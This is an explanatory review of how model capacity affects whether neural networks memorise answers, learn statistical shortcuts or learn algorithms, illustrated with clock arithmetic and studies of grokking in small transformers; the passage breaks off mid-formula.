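# Model capacity and whether neural networks learn shortcuts or algorithms

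## Algorithms, shortcuts, memorised answers and capacity

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these values until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Many functions give the same outputs on those examples but different outputs on other inputs, so a good score on the examples doesn't show which function the network has learned. It may have memorised the answers, learned a shortcut that works on questions like those in the examples but fails on others, or learned an algorithm that works on every question of that kind. Researchers study which of these a network learns and how the outcome depends on its size, or "capacity", a term with several meanings. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial problems, mainly arithmetic, logic and finding paths through graphs.

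### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock with 12 o'clock written as 0, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 12. Of the 144 ordered pairs of hours, 78 have an ordinary sum below 12, so clock addition gives the same answer as school addition. For the other 66, the ordinary sum is 12 or more and wraps round.

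Suppose that a training set contains 60 pairs, of which 57 stay below 12 and 3 wrap. A lookup table with 60 entries gets every training pair right but contains no answer for any other pair, where a blind guess is right one time in twelve. Storing the answers to individual training examples in this way is called memorisation.

Ordinary addition does nearly as well on the training pairs and keeps its score on new pairs with the same mix of sums. On 9 + 5, though, it gives 14, which is not on the clock at all. A computation of this sort, right on most instances that resemble the training data and wrong on other instances of the same task, is a shortcut. Addition modulo 12 is an algorithm, or algorithmic solution: it gives the right answer on every instance of the task, up to a stated size. (The size makes no difference with two hours on a clock. It does when the task is to add up a long list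 of them.)

A network can also mix these. Ordinary addition plus three stored exceptions fits the training set perfectly.

| Computation | The 60 training pairs | 20 new pairs, 1 of which wraps | The 62 other pairs that wrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | about 8% | about 8% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Ordinary addition with three stored exceptions | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Addition modulo 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

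The training score does not distinguish the lookup table from modular addition. Testing on new pairs with the same mix reveals the lookup table at once, but ordinary addition scores only five points below the correct algorithm, a gap that an experimenter could easily attribute to incomplete training. An out-of-distribution test, which uses instances of the same task drawn differently from the training data, reveals ordinary addition. In this case, the test would use pairs that wrap.

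*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the same succession of tests, and includes a small demonstration with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A three-layer network learned to classify the shapes by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller. A test with randomised sizes would expose that rule, but not the position rule if the shapes stayed in their usual corners. Passing an out-of-distribution test is therefore evidence against the shortcuts its designer thought of, and perhaps no others.

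### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

Nobody can write down the correct rule for interpreting photographs or medical scans in advance. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. Its flaw came to light only when it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because hospitals differ in how common the disease is among their patients.

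In the clock task, an experimenter knows the correct algorithm before training starts, decides how many wrapping pairs go into the training set, and can pick test pairs on which the candidate computations give different answers. There are only 144 cases, so checking all of them is easy. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, chose their task for similar reasons. The task is to decide which points of a graph have a path between them. An exact algorithm solves it, while a crude rule of thumb agrees with the algorithm on typical random graphs but fails on graphs designed to defeat it.

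Real training methods can also produce lopsided training sets like the one in the clock example. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) studied sums of many numbers with a large modulus (the number at which the count starts again, 12 on the clock). They note that networks learn ordinary addition easily but struggle with the wrapping. An earlier method, by Saxena and colleagues, made training easier by adding extra zeros to the sequences, which cuts the expected number of wraps by about a third. But the test sequences are drawn evenly from all possibilities, so with eight numbers and modulus 113, about 93% of them contain no zeros. Kikuchi and colleagues prove that in this case, if the average loss on zero-free test sequences is at least ε and the training loss is at most δ, test loss exceeds training loss by at least 0.93ε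 − δ. A network that does well in training but poorly on zero-free sequences will therefore do poorly on the test.

The paper's own method doesn't change the inputs, but sometimes has the model give the answer under a larger modulus. With 64 numbers, a modulus of 974,269 and 100,000 training examples, it got 97.0% of answers right within a 5% tolerance, compared with 9.5% for the older method with extra zeros. With a million examples, the older method reached 93.9%, so a mismatch between training and test data can affect how much data a model needs as much as whether it can learn the task.

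### The transformer and its training

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, with each problem written as four tokens: a number, the sign of the operation, another number and an equals sign. The clock problem "9 + 5 =" has the same form, with a vocabulary of twelve hours and two signs.

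The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises these vectors layer by layer. The length of the list is the width of the network, and the number of layers is its depth. Each layer has two parts. Attention gives every position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the weights of that mixture depend on the tokens themselves. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the existing vector and do not replace it, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes as

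h<sub>l</sub> = h<sub>l−1</sub> + a<sub>l</sub> + f<sub>l</sub>

where h<sub>l</sub> is the vector at some position after layer l, a<sub>l</sub> the output of attention and f<sub>l</sub> the output of the feed-forward part. The running sum has the name "residual stream", and the picture of it as a common channel that every component reads from and writes to goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

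In the clock problem, the vectors for 9 and 5 start at different positions. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, so attention has to bring the two numbers together before any feed-forward layer can compute something from both. Finally, the network converts the vector at the equals sign into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its answer.

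Training starts with random weights. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct answers, and its gradient shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. Experimenters often add weight decay, a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights, so if two sets of weights fit the examples equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower total loss.

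This procedure uses only the training pairs. A lookup table and modular addition can have the same loss on those 60 pairs, and which one the network learns then depends on the penalty, the starting weights, the size of the network, or how quickly gradient descent reaches each of them. The lookup table can come first, as in "grokking", where a network fits its training data early and succeeds on unseen data only much later. Starting weights matter most where the data contain no pattern. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that when networks had memorised arbitrary labels, their answers on new images depended on their starting weights.

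### Three meanings of capacity

The most common measure of a network's size is its number of parameters. This is easy to count, but it rises with both width and depth, so on its own it does not show whether a network is large because it is wide or because it is deep. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in transformer language models.

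Capacity can also mean storage, the amount of arbitrary information that a network can hold after training, with the bit as its unit. If n examples have random labels, each one of V equally likely possibilities, then recording the labels takes

K = n log<sub>2</sub> V

bits. An answer on the clock is one of twelve, or about 3.6 bits, which makes roughly 215 bits for the 60 training pairs. That figure is what a lookup table needs, and it grows with the number of pairs, while the instruction "add and keep the remainder" stays about as short for a clock with 113 hours as for one with 12. Song and Ye accordingly treat K as a worst case for a structured task. To estimate what a network can hold, they train it on random labels, where there is no rule to find and only stored answers can help.

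The remaining meaning of capacity, less ambiguously called the depth limit, is how many steps of computation a network can do in sequence. A transformer's layers run once, in order, each time it processes a sequence. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits the number of steps, though not always to one step per layer. Ye and colleagues use "capacity" in this sense, for the longest path between two points of a graph that a network with a given number of layers can handle without error.

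A network can store answers instead of computing them step by step, but this takes more capacity. Adding ten numbers on a 12-hour clock, instead of two, gives 12<sup>10</sup>, or about 62 billion, possible sequences, and a shallow network could in principle store the answer to each. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that such a network always exists for sequences of a fixed length, but would have to be exceptionally wide.

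### Two uses of the word "shortcut"

There are two ways to find where a clock hand ends up after ten moves of various numbers of hours. One is to move the hand ten times, each time from where it last stopped, which takes ten chained steps. The other is to add all ten numbers together, divide once by the number of hours on the clock, and take the remainder. Liu and colleagues call the second method a shortcut, and they use the word neutrally. They define a shortcut as a computation that reproduces the step-by-step result exactly on every sequence of length T, with a depth that grows more slowly than T. Geirhos and colleagues use the same word for rules that give wrong answers outside familiar conditions.

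The slides *Thinking Fast with Transformers* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) distinguish "computational" from "statistical" shortcuts, but the word "shortcut" alone is still used in both senses. From here on, it means only the statistical kind, such as ordinary addition on the clock. A shallow computation that replaces a step-by-step procedure is called a parallel solution, and it may be exact up to some length.

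The two senses overlap in practice. To take the remainder of a total, a network needs a correct answer for each total that can occur, and some totals are rare in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, which is the same as finding the remainder when that number is divided by two. Each digit in the training sequences was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from one half. A parallel solution learned only for common totals is therefore a shortcut in the statistical sense too.

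### What a network can represent and what training finds

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a task does not show that gradient descent will reach that setting. The clearest case is *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Each problem in the paper gives facts about Alice ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart, evil") and a query, and the task is to decide whether the query follows. Zhang and colleagues first set the weights of BERT, a widely used transformer, by hand. They proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem in their collection that needs at most n − 2 steps of reasoning, and their hand-built network solved all problems of up to ten steps.

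Then they trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems of up to six steps, generated by two methods. One method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The other picks the true and false statements first and then looks for rules consistent with them. Either method can produce every problem in the collection. On six-step problems, a network trained with the facts-first method scored 95.5% on new problems from the same method and 57.3% on problems from the other. A network trained on both kinds scored 95.6% on the mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered version of the second method.

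The drop is strong evidence that BERT had not learned the correct procedure, because that procedure would be equally accurate however the problems were sampled. It is weaker evidence about what BERT learned instead. Zhang and colleagues point to statistical cues such as the number of rules. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a long list of rules makes "true" the better guess, and no ordinary way of sampling the problems would remove that cue.

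*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) reproduced BERT's failure but also tested SIP-BART, a different transformer trained in a different way. SIP-BART was almost perfect on all three test sets, whichever dataset it had been trained on. BERT's failure therefore doesn't show that transformers in general cannot learn this task.

Training also does not always lead a network to memorise its training set, even when the network has enough capacity to do so. Song and Ye studied small transformers that, by their estimate, could store all the training answers for modular division. The transformers still learned the operation well enough to solve unseen problems as soon as they had fitted the training ones.

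## Storage capacity and networks too small to memorise

Giving a network too few parameters to store the answers seems a simple way to make it learn the rule, because a lookup table grows with the training set and a rule does not. If the network still gets the training examples right, it must have found something shorter than a list of the answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer a version of this as one theory of why language models begin to generalise, in which a model that can't store examples individually has to share information between them. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, also think that large networks tend to memorise because they have the capacity to.

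The idea is older than transformers. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, trace it to classical learning theory, which guarantees that a model unable to fit arbitrary labels will generalise, in the sense that its score on new examples drawn in the same way will be close to its training score. Both scores could still be poor, and the guarantee doesn't cover out-of-distribution tests.

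The argument also assumes that a network's storage has a measurable limit, that the training answers exceed it, that the network fits the training set anyway, and that only the rule is short enough to make this possible. Barron and White's claim about large networks further assumes that a network with room for the answers will store them.

### Counting the bits a network has stored

Song and Ye, adapting the method of Morris and colleagues, define the total memorisation of a network on n randomly labelled examples as

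M<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (log<sub>2</sub> V + log<sub>2</sub> p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>))

where V is the number of possible labels, and p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label y<sub>i</sub> of example x<sub>i</sub>. Without the network, recording one label takes log<sub>2</sub> V bits. With it, an efficient code needs only −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, and the difference is what the network has stored about that label.

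If the answers are random hours on a twelve-hour clock, a network that guesses blindly gives each answer a probability of 1/12, which adds nothing to the sum. Certainty about the correct answer adds 3.6 bits, and a probability of one half adds 2.6. Giving the correct answer a probability of only 1/48 subtracts 2 bits, so confident mistakes reduce the total.

To find the capacity, an experimenter trains copies of the same network on larger and larger random datasets. Total memorisation rises with the size of the dataset until the network is full, and the highest value is the estimate of its capacity. Repeating this for networks of several sizes gives an approximately straight line,

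Cap(P) ≈ C·P + b

where P is the number of parameters, b is a constant and C is the capacity in bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found a roughly linear relation, using random binary sequences.

This measurement gives a lower bound on what the network could hold, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Showing that a network is too small to memorise, however, requires an upper bound.

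### Why the estimates range from 0.785 to 3.6

Morris and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. They estimated that the networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Estimates for individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

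Other methods give lower values. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not lower this figure, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with that of Morris and colleagues to give a working range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

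Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter for their small transformers, which is well outside that range, probably because of their training conditions. They used strong weight decay, which penalises the larger weights that help a network store exceptions, and dropout, which randomly switches off some internal values during training and so makes precise storage harder. They also stopped after at most 5,000 passes through the data, and measured only one label per example, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token in a sequence. It is unclear how much each of these contributes. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the training as well as the network, and a value from one experiment is a poor guide to another. Song and Ye's low figure is still the right one for their own networks, because they used nearly the same settings in their arithmetic experiments.

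Morris and colleagues then applied their capacity estimate to real text, training networks on datasets of different sizes. Error on new text rose as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. (They call this fall "grokking", although it appears across datasets of different sizes rather than during one training run.) The result fits the argument well, but a larger dataset also contains more evidence about how language works, so the experiment can't show that limited capacity caused the improvement. Keeping the data fixed and changing the network would be a better test.

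### Modular division with a prime of 113

Song and Ye did this with division on a clock with a prime number of hours. Dividing a by b on this clock means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. With seven hours, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 on that clock.

With 113 hours, a can take 113 values and b can take 112, since division by zero is impossible. That gives 12,656 pairs, of which half, or 6,328, go into the training set. The vocabulary has 115 tokens (the 113 numbers and two signs), so storing the answers takes

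K = 6,328 × log<sub>2</sub> 115 ≈ 43,300 bits.

By Song and Ye's estimate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters, at 0.785 bits each, to store all the training answers. In their design, that means a width of about 38.

This threshold is a rough estimate. The largest network in their capacity measurements had only about 21,000 parameters, so the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. Using the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues would put the threshold at about 12,000 parameters.

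For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that reached near-perfect scores on both training and unseen pairs were slightly smaller than the threshold. Song and Ye conclude that gradient descent can find solutions more compact than the list of answers. The scores on unseen pairs are stronger evidence than the training scores, because stored answers would not help with pairs the network hadn't seen. A perfect training score just below a soft threshold could mean that the capacity estimate was a little low.

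### Barron and White's four networks

*Too Big to Think*, a short paper from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a stronger effect of size. Barron and White trained character-level transformers to add and subtract single digits. They withheld 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, and trained on the other 196 expressions. For their smallest network, they increased the width from 1 until the network learned the arithmetic, at a width of 14. They also trained networks with widths of 28 and 56, and a much larger one with six layers.

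In separate runs, networks of the same four designs had to memorise 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". A final set of runs combined the arithmetic and the capitals. Barron and White tested each withheld expression ten times, so scores are out of 40.

| Network | Parameters (arithmetic runs) | Withheld expressions | Capitals recalled | Withheld expressions after joint training | Capitals after joint training |
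|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, width 14 | 1,460 | 40/40 | 8.2% | 0/40 | 2.0% |
| One layer, width 28 | 5,260 | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 87.6% |
| One layer, width 56 | 19,940 | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 100% |
| Six layers, width 384 | 10.63 million | 0/40 | 100% | 0/40 | 100% |

In the arithmetic runs, the three larger networks solved all the training expressions but none of the withheld ones. The result was the same when Barron and White gave every network the same weight decay and no dropout. They also trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps, fifty times as many as in the main experiment, and it still solved none of the withheld expressions.

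This result is thin evidence for the argument. The score of 40/40 comes from one network attempting each of four expressions ten times, and repeated attempts at the same expression are not independent tests. Barron and White report one result for each network size and give no measure of how much it would vary with different starting weights. They also tested each network about 120 times, once every 250 steps, with the withheld expressions included in the test, and reported its best score. The smallest network reached a perfect score several times, so its result was not a single lucky test, but the table still shows only its best performance. The network of width 28 solved a couple of the withheld additions early in training but soon stopped solving them.

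The networks differed in learning rate, number of layers and design as well as size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.01 for the one-layer networks and 0.00001 for the largest. These differences make the largest network's failure weak evidence about capacity. A difference in learning rate can't explain the contrast between widths 14 and 28, which had the same rate, though one rate may suit some widths better than others.

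A further test used numbers from 0 to 19, leaving out problems with only single digits. The smallest network, the one that had "generalised", got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. The test was harsh because the training data never contained a two-digit number before the equals sign. Still, the network hadn't learned a general procedure for addition, and Barron and White themselves call the result narrow extrapolation. The network may not even have learned an exact rule for single digits. Only two pairs of digits were missing from an otherwise complete table, and a network could fill such a gap from neighbouring sums, such as 5 + 6 = 11 and 5 + 8 = 13.

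The smallest network may also have had room to store the answers. Single-digit additions and subtractions each have 19 possible results, so 196 answers take about 196 × log<sub>2</sub> 19, or 833 bits. The network's 1,460 parameters would hold about 1,150 bits at Song and Ye's rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, and more than 5,000 at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. This is a rough check, because both rates come from other networks that were trained differently. But if the network could have stored the answers, lack of room does not explain why it solved the withheld problems.

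Joint training produced the worst result for the argument that a shortage of storage pushes networks towards rules. The network of width 28 was visibly short of space, because it recalled fewer capitals and made mistakes on arithmetic that it had previously got right. Barron and White acknowledge that it should have been under this pressure. If the argument were right, the network should have started to solve the withheld expressions, but it solved none of them.

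### Storing facts without losing the rule

Barron and White conclude that the capacity to memorise may suppress generalisation, but Farné and colleagues describe a case where it need not. In their mathematical model, most training labels follow a hidden rule, and the rest are random "facts". A network has to apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels.

A linear classifier, the simplest network in the study, can't both apply the rule and recall the facts well. Weight decay can be set to favour either one, but no setting makes both errors reasonably low. A very wide network with a fixed random first layer, where training adjusts only the output weights, can do both. When 10% of the labels were random and the network's units passed on positive inputs and replaced negative ones with zero, it recalled the facts almost perfectly and still applied the rule well. One part of its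 internal representation followed the rule, which left other parts free to store the facts.

An equally wide network with smooth, S-shaped units failed to do well on both at once, so width alone did not produce this result. These systems are much simpler than transformers, and the calculations assume very large numbers of inputs and examples. Still, the calculations show that spare capacity is compatible with learning a rule and can be necessary when some of the answers follow no rule.

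### A shortcut with memorised exceptions

Spare capacity can also make a shortcut look better than it is, as the three stored exceptions did for ordinary addition on the clock. A network without room to store the exceptions would keep getting them wrong, so training would keep pushing it towards a better solution.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in an influential paper, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. "Overparameterisation" here means making a network larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. One of their tasks was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Another was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was correlated with gender and blond men were rare. They divided the pictures into groups, such as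 waterbirds on land, and recorded the error in the worst group. In training, they gave the rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

On the celebrity photographs, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. The widest networks fitted every training picture and misclassified more than 60% of that group, even though their average error was lower. On the bird images, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data.

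Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples that each solution has to memorise. Suppose the background gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 pictures, while the bird is hard to make out in 200. A network that uses the background has to store 50 exceptions, and one that uses the bird has to store 200. In a simplified linear model, they prove that storing more examples requires larger weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the background, but with the size of the whole training set if it uses the bird. Gradient descent on such a model ends up with the smallest weights that separate the classes, so the model uses the background. A small model can't store the exceptions, and training counts errors on rare groups more heavily, so it has to use the bird.

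This account doesn't carry over directly to arithmetic. The correct feature in the bird pictures is noisy and has exceptions of its own, but modular addition has none, so counting exceptions alone would favour the modular rule over ordinary addition.

Later work has narrowed the claim about size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of image and language networks in the ordinary way, without extra weight for rare groups. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. This is compatible with the 2020 finding, because Sagawa and colleagues also saw poor worst-group scores at every size under ordinary training. In their experiments, only the small networks benefited from the extra weight. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise treats the 2020 finding as one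 about reweighted training.

The makeup of the training data also matters. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures until all groups were the same size, increasing network size improved accuracy on the worst group. A large network trained on 3.4% of the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all of them. Removing common cases takes away the shortcut's advantage, because a network that uses it no longer has only a few exceptions to memorise.

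Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a case closer to the clock, where the correct feature has no exceptions but the model learns it more slowly than the misleading one. In their simulation, the misleading feature was right for 90% of the training examples, and the model learned it first. The remaining errors then pushed the model towards the correct feature, and it did well on new examples from the rare groups. When they added random details that made each example identifiable, the model used these details to memorise the exceptions. This removed the training errors that had pushed it towards the correct feature, so it kept relying on the misleading one.

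### When networks learn neither answers nor rule

A network with room to memorise all its training answers may still learn the rule instead, as some of Song and Ye's transformers did with division. Song and Ye attribute this to how long each kind of learning takes, since a network may learn the rule before it has had time to store the answers.

Being below the threshold prevents a network from memorising its training data, but does not help gradient descent find another way to fit the data. Song and Ye's smallest networks did badly on both training and unseen pairs within the 5,000 passes allowed. Barron and White's smallest network also did badly when it had to learn arithmetic and capitals together. It got 31% of the additions and 39% of the subtractions right, recalled 2% of the capitals, and solved none of the withheld expressions.

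A small network may also learn a method that is shorter than the list of answers but isn't the rule. In the clock example, that could be ordinary addition. A network without room to store the three exceptions will keep getting them wrong unless it learns the remainder rule with further training.

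## How model size sets the speed of memorising and generalising

Song and Ye timed how quickly networks of many sizes memorised answers and learned the rule in modular division. They wanted to test whether a network can learn the rule before it has time to memorise the answers, and to predict the network size at which grokking, the delayed success on unseen data, begins.

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in small transformers trained on modular division and similar tasks. In one of Song and Ye's runs, with a prime of 113 and about 554,000 parameters, the network got 99% of its training pairs right after about 55 epochs (passes through the training data) and 99% of the unseen pairs after about 95. The rule was already forming by epoch 25, before the network had fitted its training set. By then, the numerical patterns that dominated the finished network's weights were already stronger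 than average. In this run at least, memorising and generalising overlapped, and the network grokked because it finished fitting the training pairs before it finished learning the rule.

### Timing each kind of learning

To time memorisation on its own, Song and Ye replaced the division problems with an equal number of randomly labelled sequences. The memorisation time, T<sub>mem</sub>, is the number of epochs a network needs to get 99% of these sequences right. The generalisation time, T<sub>gen</sub>, is the number of epochs a network trained on real division problems needs to get 99% of the unseen problems right. The training and unseen pairs together cover every possible problem for that prime, so doing well on both is close to passing an exhaustive test.

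Both measurements have flaws. The random sequences hold about as much information as the division answers but don't look like division problems, and they may be easier or harder to fit. A network that is learning to divide is probably also memorising some answers, and Song and Ye acknowledge that their generalisation time doesn't separate the two.

They measured grokking as the delay between the epoch when a network reaches 99% accuracy on the training pairs and the epoch when it reaches 98% on the unseen ones. They trained ten copies at each size, with different starting weights and different splits of the data, and counted a size as consistently grokking only if all ten copies showed a delay of at least one epoch. Near the sizes where grokking begins, the shortest of the ten delays was usually between one and five epochs, so "grokking" here includes much shorter delays than it usually does.

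### Three outcomes as networks grow

The smallest networks underfit, scoring badly on both training and unseen pairs. Somewhat larger networks learned to divide without delay. In even larger networks, the training score reached its threshold before the score on unseen pairs did, and grokking appeared.

Grokking began at a larger network size than storing the training answers requires, so storage capacity alone does not determine when it starts. With a prime of 107, storing the answers takes about 49,000 parameters by Song and Ye's estimate. At about 137,000 parameters, nearly three times as many, at least one of the ten copies still generalised without delay. The networks had to reach about 145,000 parameters before all ten copies lagged. If these networks can store more than the estimate, their immediate generalisation is even more surprising.

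Experiments with longer training show why spare capacity made so little difference. With a prime of 113, two networks with about 114,000 parameters, twice the estimated storage threshold, took more than 10,000 epochs to memorise the random labels. Networks with 92,000 and 99,000 parameters had not memorised them after 30,000 epochs. Networks of this size learn to divide within a few hundred epochs, long before they could have memorised the answers.

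The scoring is also slightly biased towards immediate generalisation. Song and Ye measured training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but measured accuracy on unseen pairs after the epoch with dropout off. A network may therefore have memorised its training pairs slightly earlier than recorded. On random labels, memorisation looked two to fourteen times faster when scored with dropout off, with the largest difference in the narrowest networks. The exact size at which grokking starts depends partly on the scoring method.

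### The two fitted laws for a prime of 113

Song and Ye summarised their measurements in two formulas, fitted to ten primes from 97 to 139:

T<sub>gen</sub> = A p<sup>a</sup> P<sup>−b</sup>

T<sub>mem</sub> = B e<sup>γf</sup>, where f = K / (C·P)

Here p is the prime, P is the number of parameters, K is the number of bits in the training answers, C is the capacity in bits per parameter, and f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the training answers would fill. The fitted constants are A ≈ 8.02 × 10<sup>8</sup>, a ≈ −0.452, b ≈ 1.11, B ≈ 2.94 and γ ≈ 15.5.

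According to the first formula, doubling the number of parameters cuts the generalisation time by slightly more than half, whatever the starting size. The effect on memorisation depends on how much of the network's capacity the answers would take up. It is very large when they would take up half and modest when they would take up a tenth.

For a prime of 113, K is about 43,300 bits. The table below is arithmetic from the rounded constants and contains no measurements.

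| Parameters | Share of capacity filled (f) | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | about 267 | about 15,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | about 124 | about 212 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | about 99 | about 99 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | about 57 | about 25 |

At 200,000 parameters the formulas put generalisation well ahead, at 400,000 they put memorisation ahead, and the times are equal at about 243,000.

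Real networks with this prime started to grok at smaller sizes. At about 138,000 parameters, every copy already showed a delay of at least two epochs. The bottom row is also less reliable than the others, because for this prime Song and Ye fitted both formulas only to networks of up to about 250,000 parameters. A second fit to all their memorisation data gives about 56 epochs at 400,000 parameters, which would equal the time for generalisation. The generalisation formula also seems to underestimate the time needed at larger sizes. It gives 40 epochs for the network with 554,000 parameters, which took about 95.

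There is a plausible reason for the exponential in the memorisation formula. An update that corrects one answer disturbs others, because they share the same weights. Suppose that protecting each of n stored answers blocks c randomly chosen directions out of the P in which the weights can move. On average, the share of an intended update that survives all n corrections is

(1 − c/P)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−nc/P</sup>

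so the time needed grows roughly as e<sup>nc/P</sup>, which has the same form as the fitted law. If c is one less than the number of possible labels, γ comes out between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted values of 11.1 and 15.5. Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and nobody has measured c in a real network. They have no comparable derivation for the way generalisation time falls with size.

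### Where grokking starts and where it stops

For each of the ten primes, Song and Ye compared the model size at which the two measured times cross with the smallest size that grokked consistently. The two sizes put the primes in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, the crossing tended to overestimate the number of parameters needed, as grokking typically began about 32% below it.

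A high rank correlation is limited evidence here, because larger primes bring more training pairs and would probably need larger networks on any theory. The better evidence is that the crossing gave more accurate predictions than either the prime or the storage threshold alone. However, there are only ten data points, and the generalisation time and the grokking delay both come from the same record of accuracy on unseen pairs. The test therefore shows that the two times help to explain where grokking starts, but it isn't an independent forecast.

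The formulas also make a prediction about primes outside the fitted range. Setting them equal and writing x for γf gives

x − b ln x = R(p), where R(p) = ln(A p<sup>a</sup> / B) − b ln(γK / C)

The left-hand side can't be smaller than b(1 − ln b), which is about 0.99. The right-hand side is about 2.1 for a prime of 113 and falls as the prime grows, since K grows slightly faster than the square of the prime. Above a prime of about 168 (uncertainty interval 149 to 193), the two sides can't be equal. According to the formulas, networks of every size then generalise faster than they memorise, and none should grok consistently. A larger prime means more answers to store, so a network has to be larger before it can memorise them quickly, and a network of that size also generalises quickly.

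Consistent grokking became rarer in tests with larger primes, but Song and Ye found five cases above 168, three with a prime of 173 and one each with 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried. That result depends on their rule that all ten copies must lag. With a prime of 197 and about 3.3 million parameters, eight of ten copies showed a delay of one or two epochs.

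Changing the amount of data gave clearer support. With a prime of 197 and half the pairs in the training set, no sampled model size grokked consistently. When Song and Ye trained on fewer pairs, consistent grokking returned, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. That is the expected direction, because fewer answers take less time to memorise.

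The approach also ranked the primes well for modular addition and multiplication, with five primes for each operation. The results for depth and the scale of the starting weights are inconclusive. Song and Ye tried networks with two to ten layers, but could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 combinations of depth and prime. When they varied the scale of the starting weights, they could locate both in 5 of 15 cases. Nearly everything known about these two times therefore concerns the width of two-layer networks.

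### Why training abandons memorised answers

The speed of learning can explain why a network memorises answers first, but it doesn't seem to explain why a network that already gets every training pair right would later replace those memorised answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay causes the change.

They imagine two circuits in the same network, where a circuit is a part that carries out an identifiable computation. One has memorised the training answers and the other applies the rule. Both get every training example right, and training minimises

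L = L<sub>error</sub> + (α/2)‖θ‖<sup>2</sup>

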